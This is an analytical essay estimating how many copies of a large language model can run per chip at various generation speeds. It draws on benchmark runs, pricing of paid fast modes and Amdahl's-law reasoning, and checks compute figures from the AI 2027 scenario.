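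The ratio is sound, but 236 is probably far too high. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists token throughput separately from input and output throughput, and the benchmark's raw files show that the headline figure is the sum of the two. asb's blog post *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results* reproduces files from December 2025, when the benchmark still had its older name. In one run, eight GB200 chips served DeepSeek-R1 with 32 requests in progress, each with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and a reply of about 1,000. The file lists a throughput of 1,392 tokens a second per chip and a speed of 47 tokens a second per request. Dividing throughput by speed and multiplying by eight chips gives 237 copies, seven times the number of requests. The chips processed 11,100 tokens a second but wrote only 1,230 of them, enough for 26 copies.

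The same file gives output as 309 tokens a second per chip, averaged over only the four chips that were writing. The other four were reading prompts. Dividing 309 by 47 gives 6.6 copies per writing chip, or 3.3 per chip across all eight.

How far to correct Shan and colleagues' curve depends on the length of its prompts.

| Tokens counted in the throughput | Copies per chip at 25 tokens a second | Copies per chip at 260 | Ratio |
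|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 236 | 0.77 | 307 |
| 1,000 read for every 1,000 written | 118 | 0.38 | 307 |
| 8,000 read for every 1,000 written | 26 | 0.085 | 307 |

The requests have the same shape at both speeds, so the correction divides both throughputs by the same number and the ratio stays the same. With the longer prompts, a fast copy takes up about twelve chips.

### A curve with the requests counted

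The files that asb collected also record the number of requests and chips, so one can count copies without using throughput. The table shows runs of DeepSeek-R1 on GB200 chips with 4-bit weights, multi-token prediction and the longer prompts. The chip counts include the chips that read prompts.

| Tokens a second per copy | Chips | Requests in progress | Requests per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 32 | 2,150 | 67 |
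| 55 | 48 | 1,075 | 22 |
| 98 | 64 | 538 | 8.4 |
| 129 | 52 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 178 | 28 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 28 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 279 | 28 | 3 | 0.11 |

The number of requests per chip falls by a factor of 314 as the speed of each request rises from 23 to 250 tokens a second, close to the factor of 307 from Shan and colleagues' curve. Most of the loss comes at the fast end. Making each copy 4.3 times as fast, from 23 to 98 tokens a second, cuts the number of copies per chip by a factor of 8, while the further 2.5-fold increase to 250 cuts it by a factor of 39. The fast runs also rely heavily on multi-token prediction. Without it, the same six requests on 28 chips ran at 137 tokens a second.

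Because asb also calculated the energy used per request, these runs can be converted into copies per megawatt. Dividing that energy by the time a request takes gives about 36 watts per request at 23 tokens a second and 11 kilowatts at 250 tokens a second. A megawatt therefore runs about 28,000 of the slow requests at once, or 88 of the fast ones. Both runs come to roughly 2.4 kilowatts per chip, so the calculation evidently assumes that a chip draws the same power whatever its load. If lightly loaded chips draw less, a megawatt would run somewhat more of the fast requests.

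Some requests in progress are still waiting for their first token, so they don't yet count as copies. In the runs in the table, roughly nine in ten requests were generating tokens at any moment. In another run, 72 chips had 8,192 requests in progress, or 114 per chip, and each copy generated 47 tokens a second. Replies averaged about 920 tokens, so generating one took about 20 seconds, but the average request took 124 seconds from start to finish. This means only about 1,300 copies were generating tokens at once, or 18 per chip. With a quarter as many requests in progress, the system completed nearly as many per second at the same speed per copy, so the extra requests had mostly been waiting in a queue.

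InferenceX now also publishes a speed that includes the wait, calculated as output tokens divided by the total time for the request. For the 8,192 requests, it would be about 7 tokens a second instead of 47. This lower speed is the one to use when counting all requests in progress as copies. In AgentX, the benchmark built from coding-agent sessions, the reported concurrency doesn't give the number of copies, because SemiAnalysis defines it as the number of live sessions, and a session may have several subagents writing at once or none while a tool runs. Dividing output throughput by writing speed still gives the number of copies.

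### How well the estimates hold up

The measurements also test the rough method used for the eight-chip B200 server, with Epoch AI's corrections for bandwidth and fixed delay. For DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit weights and texts of about 8,000 tokens, the method predicts 99 tokens a second with 4 copies, 50 with 16 and 27 with 64. The runs in asb's files reached 101, 54 and 22. This agreement is closer than one might expect, because Epoch AI fitted the two corrections to a different model, Kimi K2.5. For ordinary software on a single server, the method seems good enough to fill gaps between benchmark results.

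The DeepSeek-R1 table works less well for a whole rack. At 35 tokens a second, interpolating in it gives about 40 copies per chip, while Epoch AI estimated about 160 for Kimi K2.6. The models differ, and software had improved in the months between, but Epoch AI also notes that the largest Kimi experiments in its data used systems much smaller than a full rack.

Throughput depends heavily on tuning for the particular model. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports 2,792 tokens a second per chip for GLM-5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with each copy running at 50 tokens a second. Only a ninth of those tokens are output, which leaves 6.2 copies per chip. The same automated summary gives the fastest time per token as 0.0 milliseconds, so not all of its figures are reliable. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5* reports that the GB200 rack reached only 1,553 tokens a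 second per chip at that speed, or 3.5 copies. The order is reversed for DeepSeek-R1. Without speculation, the GB200 system ran about 11 requests per chip at 59 tokens a second, and B200 chips ran 4 at 55. Large groups of linked chips should have the advantage for both models, so the GLM-5 result probably reflects unfinished software. SemiAnalysis also describes a software update that raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput on the same 16 B200 chips from 508 to 907 tokens a second per chip.

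A measured count is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for the hardware, especially for a company that can spend months tuning its software for one model.

### Why ordinary software falls short

Theory and practice differ most at the fast end of the curve. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but with 4-bit weights, generating a single copy requires reading only about 21 gigabytes per token. Eight B200 chips can read that in a third of a millisecond, which would allow 3,047 tokens a second without speculation. The best results Shan and colleagues list for conventional software are 256 tokens a second with short prompts and 181 with 8,000-token prompts. Reported commercial speeds are similar. Baseten's *How we built the fastest GLM 5 API* gives 186 for GLM-5, and its *How we built the world’s fastest API for GLM-5.2* gives 280 for a later version. Both Baseten systems used multi-token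 prediction, so they completed fewer passes per second than tokens.

Most of the missing time goes into the gaps between kernels, the small programs that make up a forward pass. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues examined these gaps in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, using a model small enough to run on one chip. They found that starting a kernel on an H100 took about 2.1 microseconds. CUDA graphs, a standard technique that records the whole sequence of kernels in advance and replays it, reduced this only to 1.3 microseconds.

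Synchronisation adds further delay, because a kernel normally can't begin until every part of the previous one has finished. A B200 has 148 processors. If a kernel consists of 512 equal pieces of work, the processors complete three full rounds, and 80 of them are idle in the fourth. The next kernel then has to wait for its first weights to arrive from memory, although the chip could have been fetching them during the idle time.

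Spector and colleagues put the total at an optimistic 5 microseconds per kernel. Their model has 16 layers with seven kernels each, so the gaps add 0.56 milliseconds to the 0.74 that an H100 needs to read the weights, and the speed falls from 1,350 tokens a second to about 770. With the same gaps per layer, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would lose 2.1 milliseconds per pass, more than six times as long as the eight B200s need to read GLM-5's active weights. Large mixture-of-experts models also lose time to communication between chips, so the real loss is probably greater.

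To fix this, they merged the whole forward pass into one kernel, which begins loading the next weights while it finishes the current operation. On the H100, this used 78% of the memory bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for the common serving programs vLLM and SGLang. On a B200, a pass took about 600 microseconds, still almost twice the theoretical minimum. The chip spent only 30 of those microseconds waiting for weights, but 250 storing and reloading intermediate results, which involve little data but have to arrive before the next operation can start.

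Higher memory bandwidth would not shorten those 250 microseconds much. Shan and colleagues point out that each generation of chips has two to three times the bandwidth of the last, while the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved. New chips should therefore raise the number of copies at moderate speeds more than the top speed.

### One program, one copy, eight chips

TileRT applies the same idea to models spread over eight chips. Its single program divides each operation into small tiles. Some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate or communicate, so a tile can move on before the rest of its operation has finished. The chips can also do different work. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one chip selects the relevant earlier tokens and the other seven compute attention.

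In Shan and colleagues' tests on GLM-5 with 8-bit weights, this produced 340 tokens a second with long prompts and 494 with short ones. Conventional software at the same precision reached 114 and 136. After the prompt was processed, the reply took 3.0 seconds with TileRT, 6.5 with the fastest conventional system and 18.2 on AMD's MI355X chips.

TileRT is also in commercial use. *GLM-5.1 Reaching 400 Tokens/s* (2026) describes a fast version of GLM-5.1, which TileRT says went live in May 2026. A month later, TileRT announced a higher speed for a larger model in *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model*.

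One copy per server would mean one copy per eight chips, but the benchmark results imply fewer copies per chip. The benchmark's 160 tokens a second per chip include about 18 output tokens, or a ninth of the total. Dividing 18 by one copy's output speed of 340 tokens a second gives 0.05 copies per chip, or one copy per 19 chips. This is probably because the average includes a second eight-chip server that processes prompts. The sixteen chips would then have 0.84 copies between them, about what one would expect from a single copy with short breaks between requests. Processing prompts for one copy uses little of the second server's capacity, so a company could use it to supply several fast servers and get closer to one copy per eight chips.

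Shan and colleagues compare TileRT with a GB300 result in which a rack of 72 chips serves 12 requests, each at 154 tokens a second. TileRT is 2.2 times as fast and, judging by throughput, runs three tenths as many copies per chip. It is nearly seven times as fast as conventional B200 software, which runs at 50 tokens a second, but runs less than a hundredth as many copies.

The limit of one copy comes from the software. In the ideal bandwidth calculation for a DeepSeek-sized model, the same kind of server could run seven copies at 400 tokens a second, even with texts of 20,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues plan to test TileRT with two, four and eight copies, though they call support for more than one an ambitious goal. Engineers must also redo much of the work whenever a model's attention or routing changes, so TileRT supports only a few models. This would matter less to an AI company that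 runs hundreds of thousands of copies of a single model.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

Some companies avoid reading from external memory by building chips with much more memory beside the processors. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. According to Shan and colleagues, its CS-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and reads it at 21 petabytes a second, about 330 times the combined bandwidth of eight B200s. Groq uses many small chips that run on a schedule fixed in advance. SambaNova combines a small on-chip memory with two larger, slower kinds, so the whole model doesn't have to fit on the processors.

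Memory capacity limits Cerebras and Groq. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5's weights take up 372 gigabytes, which requires nine Cerebras wafers or about 1,600 Groq chips of 230 megabytes each, before counting any KV cache. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 17 wafers.

Nine wafers hold 396 gigabytes in total, which leaves 24 gigabytes for the caches if those also stay on the wafers. If GLM-5's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, at 70 kilobytes per token, 24 gigabytes is enough for about 42 copies with 8,000 tokens each, or between four and five per wafer. With the 140,000 tokens typical of a coding agent, it is enough for two copies across all nine wafers. Each additional wafer would hold about four more copies of that length.

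Running fewer copies on a wafer gains almost no speed, because reading memory already takes so little time. A wafer can read its entire memory in 2 microseconds, whereas an H100 needs 24 milliseconds. Even if a token has to pass through nine wafers in turn, reading takes less than 20 microseconds. Delays and arithmetic limit the speed, and memory capacity limits the number of copies. A company with wafers would normally fill the available memory and buy more wafers if it wanted more copies.

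Public figures for these systems mostly concern speed. IntuitionLabs' *Measuring AI Serving Performance* cites Cerebras's claim of up to 750 tokens a second as an example of a vendor figure that readers should keep separate from independent measurements. Calculating the number of copies from that figure would also require the number of wafers and simultaneous users. InferenceX covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI but none from these three companies, so it offers no comparable count of copies per unit or per megawatt.

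On-chip memory has its clearest advantage with dense models. Eight B200s need 1.1 milliseconds to read 70 billion parameters at one byte each, which limits a copy to about 910 tokens a second without speculation, regardless of the software. Shan and colleagues say Cerebras serves a dense model of this size faster than any eight-chip server could. The limit for a sparse model such as GLM-5 is much higher, and better software on ordinary chips can still close much of the speed gap with on-chip memory.

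### Fast and slow copies in one fleet

A company can run its copies at different speeds. vLLM (2026) describes a setup in which fast TileRT servers and ordinary writing servers share one prompt-reading pool. A router marks each urgent request with the address of a fast server and limits the pool to one token. The pool reads the prompt, writes that token and passes the cache to the fast server, which writes the rest. Unmarked requests go to the ordinary servers. The pool can read prompts for both kinds of request in the same forward pass, so adding a fast service changes nothing for the other users.

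A fleet's average speed is a poor guide to how many copies it runs. Suppose a company has 1,000 GB200 chips serving DeepSeek-R1. If every copy runs at 98 tokens a second, the company can run about 8,400 copies, based on the measured curve. It could reach the same average with a third of its copies at 250 tokens a second and the rest at 23, but then it would have only about 640 copies, and the 213 fast ones would occupy 994 of the 1,000 chips.

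A company can also advertise its total number of copies alongside a speed that only a few of them reach. With 900 chips at the slow setting and 100 at the fast one, the company would have about 60,000 slow copies and 21 fast ones. It could truthfully advertise both 60,000 copies and speeds of 250 tokens a second. A useful claim would give the number of copies at each speed, or at least the speed that most copies reach.

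Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, is preparing a benchmark called AgentPerf that measures something close to a copy count. It searches for the largest number of simultaneous users a system can support while meeting set targets for output speed and time to first token. The speed target applies at the 25th percentile, so at least three quarters of the queries must meet it.

### Common misreadings

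The most serious mistake is to combine a system's top speed with its top throughput. In insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Llama 4 Maverick* (2025), Nvidia reports 1,000 tokens a second per user and 72,000 per server for the same model. The 72,000 comes from a separate configuration built for throughput, so dividing it by 1,000 doesn't show that a server can run 72 copies at 1,000 tokens a second. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, the fastest setting in the table ran 0.11 copies per chip at 279 tokens a second. Dividing the slowest setting's output by that speed gives 5.5 copies per chip, which is 50 times too high.

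Short prompts also inflate the count. In asb's files, a GB200 chip running without speculative decoding handles 358 requests at 19 tokens a second each when prompts have 1,000 tokens, but only 77 at almost the same speed when prompts have 8,000. Coding agents use far longer texts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, those totals equal 168, 50 and 4 copies per chip.

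Results for small models are a poor guide to the large ones in the forecasts. At 93 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, two B200 chips ran 128 requests of GPT-OSS 120B at once, while four ran only 4 requests of DeepSeek-R1, which has five to six times as many parameters. The smaller model had 64 times as many copies per chip.

The table below lists measured results for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. The copy counts for asb's runs are the number of requests in progress. The others are calculated from throughput, assuming that a ninth of the tokens are output. For TileRT, the lower figure includes the chips that read prompts.

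| Configuration | Tokens a second per copy | Copies per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 GB200 chips | 23 | 67 | asb |
| DeepSeek-R1, 64 GB200 chips | 98 | 8.4 | asb |
| DeepSeek-R1, 28 GB200 chips | 250 | 0.21 | asb |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4 B200 chips | 93 | 1 | asb |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 2 B200 chips | 93 | 64 | asb |
| GLM-5, B200 chips | 50 | 6.2 | SemiAnalysis |
| GLM-5, rack of 72 GB300 chips | 154 | 0.17 | Shan and colleagues |
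| GLM-5, B200 chips with TileRT | 340 | 0.05 to 0.125 | Shan and colleagues |

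## What extra speed is worth: paid fast modes and work that cannot be divided

Running copies of a model faster means running fewer of them and usually producing less total output, so extra speed is worthwhile only if the work gains more from it than it loses. Since early 2026, AI companies have sold faster versions of their best models at higher prices. Those prices give some idea of what speed costs to provide and what customers think it is worth.

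### What the companies charge

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists standard prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much for both.

Anthropic's first fast mode, released on 7 February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, was much more expensive. A million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25, six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup (Willison, 2026), although Anthropic charged half that until 16 February. Fast mode for the later Opus 4.8 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard price, and fast mode for Opus 5.5 also costs twice the standard price.

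OpenAI's premium fell as well. An earlier fast mode for Codex, its coding agent, ran GPT-5.5 at 1.5 times the normal speed and used 2.5 times as many credits, according to OpenAI's *Speed*. The fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, offers up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, according to *Fast mode*.

OpenAI also sells a much faster tier called Ultrafast, which *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August for GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, or 14 times the standard speed. Before that, OpenAI offered such speeds only on smaller models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second (Neowin, *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*). In September, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to the larger GPT-6 Astra, at up to eight times the standard speed in Codex, or about 300 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists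 $300 per million output tokens for Astra on Ultrafast, six times the standard $50. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

The "up to" speeds in these offers are maximums, and customers may get less. If 750 tokens a second is 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard speed is about 54. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a target of more than 80 tokens a second for that model's fast mode, and 80 is only about 1.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI doesn't guarantee any speed for GPT-6 Astra's fast mode. Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests on to AI providers, reports a median of 84 tokens a second for that mode, a little over twice Astra's standard speed.

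At 300 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra writes 23 times as fast as a person thinks by Dean's baseline, and 36 times as fast by Steinhardt's. A frontier model that runs at about thirty times human speed is therefore already on sale. But OpenAI opened the August preview only to selected customers and planned to admit more as capacity grew, so copies running at that speed were evidently scarce.

### From prices to copies

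Suppose a company's prices followed the chip time that each token takes. A doubled price would then mean that the same chips write half as many tokens, and each copy would use up those tokens faster. So

share of copies left = 1 ÷ (speed multiple × price multiple)

| Service | Speed multiple | Price multiple | Implied share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, launch discount | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
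| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, full price | 2.5 | 6 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 fast mode in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 2% |

By this reasoning, chips that run 1,000 standard copies of Fable 5.2 could run 200 fast ones, or a fifth as many. That is believable because it falls between two results from the DeepSeek-R1 measurements. Making copies 2.4 times as fast cut their number to a third at the slow end of the curve, and a similar speedup in the middle of the curve cut it to a ninth.

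However, the first two rows show that this estimate is unreliable. The implied share of copies halved when Anthropic's launch discount ended, though presumably nothing had changed in the data centre. OpenAI's planned price increase in March 2027 will have the same effect.

Profit margins could distort the figure even more. In Erdil's data from 2024, providers of open models seemed to charge less than twice what they paid to rent the chips. Those providers compete to serve identical models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI control theirs. If the standard service cost Anthropic a quarter of its price and fast mode cost its full price, each fast token would take eight times as much chip time as a standard one, and only 5% of the copies would be left. A higher margin on fast mode than on the standard service would have the opposite effect.

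The premium may also reflect a shortage of fast servers. Anthropic gives fast mode separate usage limits, and its coding tool drops back to standard speed when a customer exceeds them. A company with only a few fast servers might set whatever price keeps them busy without a queue.

The calculation is hardly meaningful for Ultrafast. On the DeepSeek-R1 curve, a similar eightfold increase, from 35 to 279 tokens a second, cut the copies per chip from about 40 to 0.11, leaving 0.3% of them rather than 2%. Better software could explain the gap, but so could different hardware. A wafer that runs fast copies could not have been used to run slow ones on Nvidia chips, so Ultrafast's price reflects the cost of wafers rather than the number of slow copies given up.

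Input tokens further complicate the estimate. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the mode speeds up writing but has little effect on the time to first token, yet the premium applies to the prompt too. Suppose a coding agent sends Fable 5.2 a prompt of 25,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The prompt costs 20 cents and the reply 4 cents, so fast mode adds 24 cents. If reading the prompt takes no more chip time than before, the whole 24 cents is for the reply, which now costs seven times as much. The implied share of copies drops from 20% to 6%. If the system has already stored 24,000 of the prompt's tokens, for which Anthropic charges far less, the share is 17%. The same price list therefore gives estimates that differ by a factor of three, even before accounting for margins.

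### The part that has to be done in order

Whether a user should give up copies for speed depends mostly on how much of the work can be divided. Some steps can't start until others have finished. For example, a programmer can't fix a bug before finding it. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the indivisible part limits the gain from adding workers. If a tenth of a job has to be done in order, adding workers can't make the whole job more than ten times faster.

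With copies that also differ in speed, the rule becomes

finishing time = (serial hours + divisible hours ÷ copies) ÷ speed multiple + waiting hours

Serial and divisible hours are how long one standard copy would take to do each part of the work. Waiting hours are spent on tests and experiments, and don't depend on how fast the model writes.

Suppose one standard copy would take 100 hours to finish a project, with no waiting. The company can assign the project 100 standard copies, 20 copies at 2.5 times the speed, or 2 copies at 8 times the speed. These options follow the shares implied by the prices of Fable 5.2's fast mode and of Ultrafast. The table gives the hours each option takes.

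| Serial hours out of 100 | 100 standard copies | 20 copies at 2.5 times | 2 copies at 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 9.4 |

Twenty fast copies write half as much in total as a hundred standard ones, but they finish first if more than 1.6% of the work is serial. The hundred copies finish the divisible part quickly and then can only wait for the serial part. If the company had only 10 standard copies to trade for 2 fast ones, the serial share would have to exceed 14% for the fast ones to finish first. Speed is therefore worth most to a company that has more copies than its projects can use. An AI company with hundreds of thousands of copies might be in that position, or it might have thousands of projects to spread them over.

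### Tools, tests and experiments

Extra speed helps less when a project also involves waiting. If the project with 20 serial hours also needs 10 hours of tests that nobody can run in parallel or speed up, the three options take 30.8, 19.6 and 17.5 hours. The 2.5-fold speedup then makes the whole project 1.6 times as fast, instead of 2.2 times without the tests.

Coding agents make many short requests to the model, so the delay before each response reduces the benefit of faster generation. Vercel's median time to first token for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode is 1.1 seconds. If an agent writes 300 tokens between tool calls, generating them takes 8 seconds at standard speed and 1 second on Ultrafast. Adding 1.1 seconds to both gives 9.1 and 2.1 seconds, which reduces the speedup from eightfold to little more than fourfold, even without counting the time tools take to run. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*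 recommends keeping one connection open between tool calls to save some of this overhead.

Experiments can take far longer than the model's own work. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and the company reports that Ultrafast is beginning to allow several rounds in a working day. This can happen only when the experiments are short. If the model works for two hours per round and the experiment runs for ten minutes, an eightfold speedup cuts the round from 130 minutes to 25. If the experiment trains another model for eight hours, the same speedup cuts the round from 10 hours to 8.25. In that case a company would do better to move chips from its copies of the model to the experiment, provided the experiment can use them.

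A company can also shorten a task by using fewer tokens, which doesn't reduce the number of copies it can run. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored nearly the same on a programming test. Fable cost $6.72 per task and Opus, at its highest effort setting, cost $12.82, even though Fable's price per token was twice as high. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Fable used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus. At the same speed per token, Fable would spend about a quarter as long writing, which is a bigger gain than fast mode offers.

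### Researchers who step on each other's toes

Amdahl's law treats the divisible part of a job as perfectly divisible, but researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and pursue ideas that a colleague's result would have ruled out. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In growth models that follow the economist Charles Jones, the flow of new ideas is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. With a λ of 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

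Faster researchers don't suffer this discount. If everyone in a lab thinks twice as fast and the experiments keep up, the lab does in one year what it would have done in two, duplication included. So, for copies of a model,

pace of research = speed × copies^λ

Fable 5.2's prices imply that the lab can get 2.5 times the speed by running a fifth as many copies. This trade leaves the pace unchanged if λ is 0.57. The lab should choose speed if λ is lower than that, and more copies if it is higher.

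In the DeepSeek-R1 measurements, raising speed from 23 to 98 tokens a second cuts the number of copies to an eighth, which by the formula is worthwhile if λ is below 0.70. Raising it again from 98 to 250 cuts the remaining copies to about a fortieth, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.25. A lab with a λ of 0.5 would gain about 50% in pace from the first step, then lose 60% of that pace in the second. On that hardware, it should run its copies at about 100 tokens a second, well short of thirty times the speed of human thought.

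Nobody knows the right λ for copies of an AI model. The exponent is hard to measure even for human researchers, and modellers mostly assume a value. Copies of one model have the same training and may well produce the same ideas, which would make λ lower. They may also coordinate better than people do, for instance by reading everything the others have written, which would make it higher. If progress is limited by how long experiments take, the formula also overstates the benefit of speed, because a faster copy spends more of its time waiting for results.

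### What customers will pay for speed

Erdil tried to infer the value of speed from what customers buy. The paper assumes that a typical customer chooses the service with the highest value of

(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per token

If α is 1, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth twice as much. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Epoch AI needed an α of about 3, which makes the faster token worth eight times as much. The paper's text gives 3, but the caption of its main results table gives 4, which would make the faster token worth sixteen times as much.

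Either value is hard to reconcile with today's prices. If α were 3, tokens at 2.5 times the speed would be worth nearly 16 times as much. Anthropic charges only twice as much for them, so every customer would want fast mode. A customer who could use fast mode but prefers the standard service has an α below 0.76.

A small test by WorkOS, a software company, suggests that the extra speed is a worse deal in practice. On OpenAI's priority tier, as fast mode was then called, a coding task took a median of 1,052 seconds instead of 1,544. It ran 1.47 times as fast but cost 1.9 times as much, so the tier is worth its price only to a customer with an α above 1.7. WorkOS ran each version only four times and calculated the costs from list prices.

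The mismatch probably arises because Erdil's exponent describes a single typical customer and includes any error in the paper's estimates of what speed costs. Customers differ a great deal. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, when a person is waiting, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI likewise advises against fast mode for large background jobs, and it takes 40% off the standard price of some models for work that can wait up to eight hours.

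That advice is for ordinary customers, who lose little if an overnight job takes until morning. A company racing its rivals to a better model has a reason to hurry even when no person is watching the output, so the advice gives little reason to doubt forecasts in which such a company runs its autonomous researchers at enormous speed.

The customer's exponent, α, can be compared directly with the researcher's exponent, λ. With a fixed set of chips and prices proportional to chip time, maximizing speed^α ÷ price is the same as maximizing speed^(α+1) × copies. The research formula ranks the options in the same order if α + 1 = 1/λ. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to an α of 1, and Erdil's α of 3 corresponds to a λ of 0.25. To value speed as highly as Erdil's typical customer, a lab would have to believe that running sixteen times as many copies would only double its pace.

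### Work that suits many slow copies

Most of the work AI companies sell can be divided among many copies of a model. If a thousand customers each want an hour's work, the order in which the company serves them doesn't matter to them as long as no one waits too long. Serving them on a few fast copies would use more chips for the same output.

Search is another good use for slow copies, if correct answers are easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success. If a hundred standard copies make one attempt each, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. In the same time, twenty copies at 2.5 times the speed make 50 attempts and have a 92% chance, while two copies at 8 times the speed make 16 attempts and have a 56% chance. The fast copies get their first results sooner, which helps if a failed attempt can be used to improve the next one. The calculation assumes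 that attempts fail independently. If all copies of a model get stuck in the same place, extra attempts add very little.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, on engineering work lasting several days. In such a team, the lead agent does much of the serial work and the subagents do most of the rest, so they don't all need to run at the same speed. In the project with 20 serial hours and no waiting, suppose the company replaces 48 of its 100 standard copies with one copy that runs 8 times as fast. The fast copy finishes the serial part in 2.5 hours, and the 52 standard copies then finish the divisible part in 1.5 hours. The project takes 4 hours, compared with 7.5 for the best of the three uniform teams.

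## Checking the AI 2027 claim

*AI 2027* has OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed in September. These speeds are about 400 and 665 tokens a second by Dean's baseline, which one of the scenario's charts also uses. Steinhardt's lower baseline puts them at 250 and 420 tokens a second, which would be easier to reach.

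The scenario equates the 200,000 March copies with only 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's writers, explain that one automated coder uses the equivalent of about four copies of Agent-3. The workforce therefore does as much coding as 1.5 million people at normal speed, not the 6 million you get by multiplying 200,000 by 30. But 200,000 is still the relevant number for the hardware, because the chips have to generate text for every copy.

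### Where the forecasts differ

Dean's supplement has a table for each quarter of 2027 and a more ambitious figure in its summary. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the total output each claim requires.

| Claim | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, March | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| Scenario, September | 300,000 | 665 | 200 million |
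| Supplement, first quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Supplement, second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Supplement, third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Supplement, fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Supplement, summary for the end of 2027 | 1,000,000 | 665 | 665 million |

The scenario's total output is close to the quarterly table's, with 80 million tokens a second against 69 million in March and 200 million against 180 million in September, but the scenario has fewer copies running faster. The summary's million copies would produce 2.6 times as many tokens a second as the copies in the table's last row, although both describe the end of 2027 and the same 6% of the company's compute. The supplement's text gives a third version, an average over the year of around 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed. Both figures are lower than the table's.

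### Rebuilding the calculation

Dean's calculation uses a hypothetical chip that the leading AI company designs for itself in 2027, with 720 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 17.8 terabytes of memory and the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s. The company has 4,000 of them for running automated researchers in the first quarter and 10,000 in the fourth.

The model has 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, so its weights take up 5 terabytes. It has 250 layers, and its internal representation of each token is 50,000 numbers wide. With an average text of 20,000 tokens, the cache for one copy is

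20,000 tokens × 250 layers × 50,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes

The 0.1 assumes that attention heads share keys and values, which cuts the cache to a tenth.

Dean calculates two extremes for 1,000 chips. At the slow end, each chip holds its own instance of the model. On each chip, the weights take 5 terabytes and another 1.8 are set aside, which leaves 11 terabytes for the caches of 440 copies. Each pass reads 16 terabytes, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. At the fast end, each instance spans ten chips and runs only ten copies. Each pass reads about 5.3 terabytes at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so 1,000 copies run at about 1,350 tokens a second each.

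The same reasoning gives the number of copies at any speed in between. Let s be the speed in tokens per second and n the number of chips per instance. In the 1/s seconds that a pass may last, an instance can read 720n/s terabytes. It has to read 5 terabytes of weights and 0.025 for each copy, so

copies per instance = (720n/s − 5) ÷ 0.025

With 4,000 chips there are 4,000/n instances. Multiplying the two gives

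copies = 160,000 × (720/s − 5/n)

Dean doesn't give n, the number of chips per instance, for the quarterly table, but n = 4 reproduces the first row. At 230 tokens a second, the formula gives 160,000 × (3.13 − 1.25), or about 301,000 copies, compared with the published 300,000.

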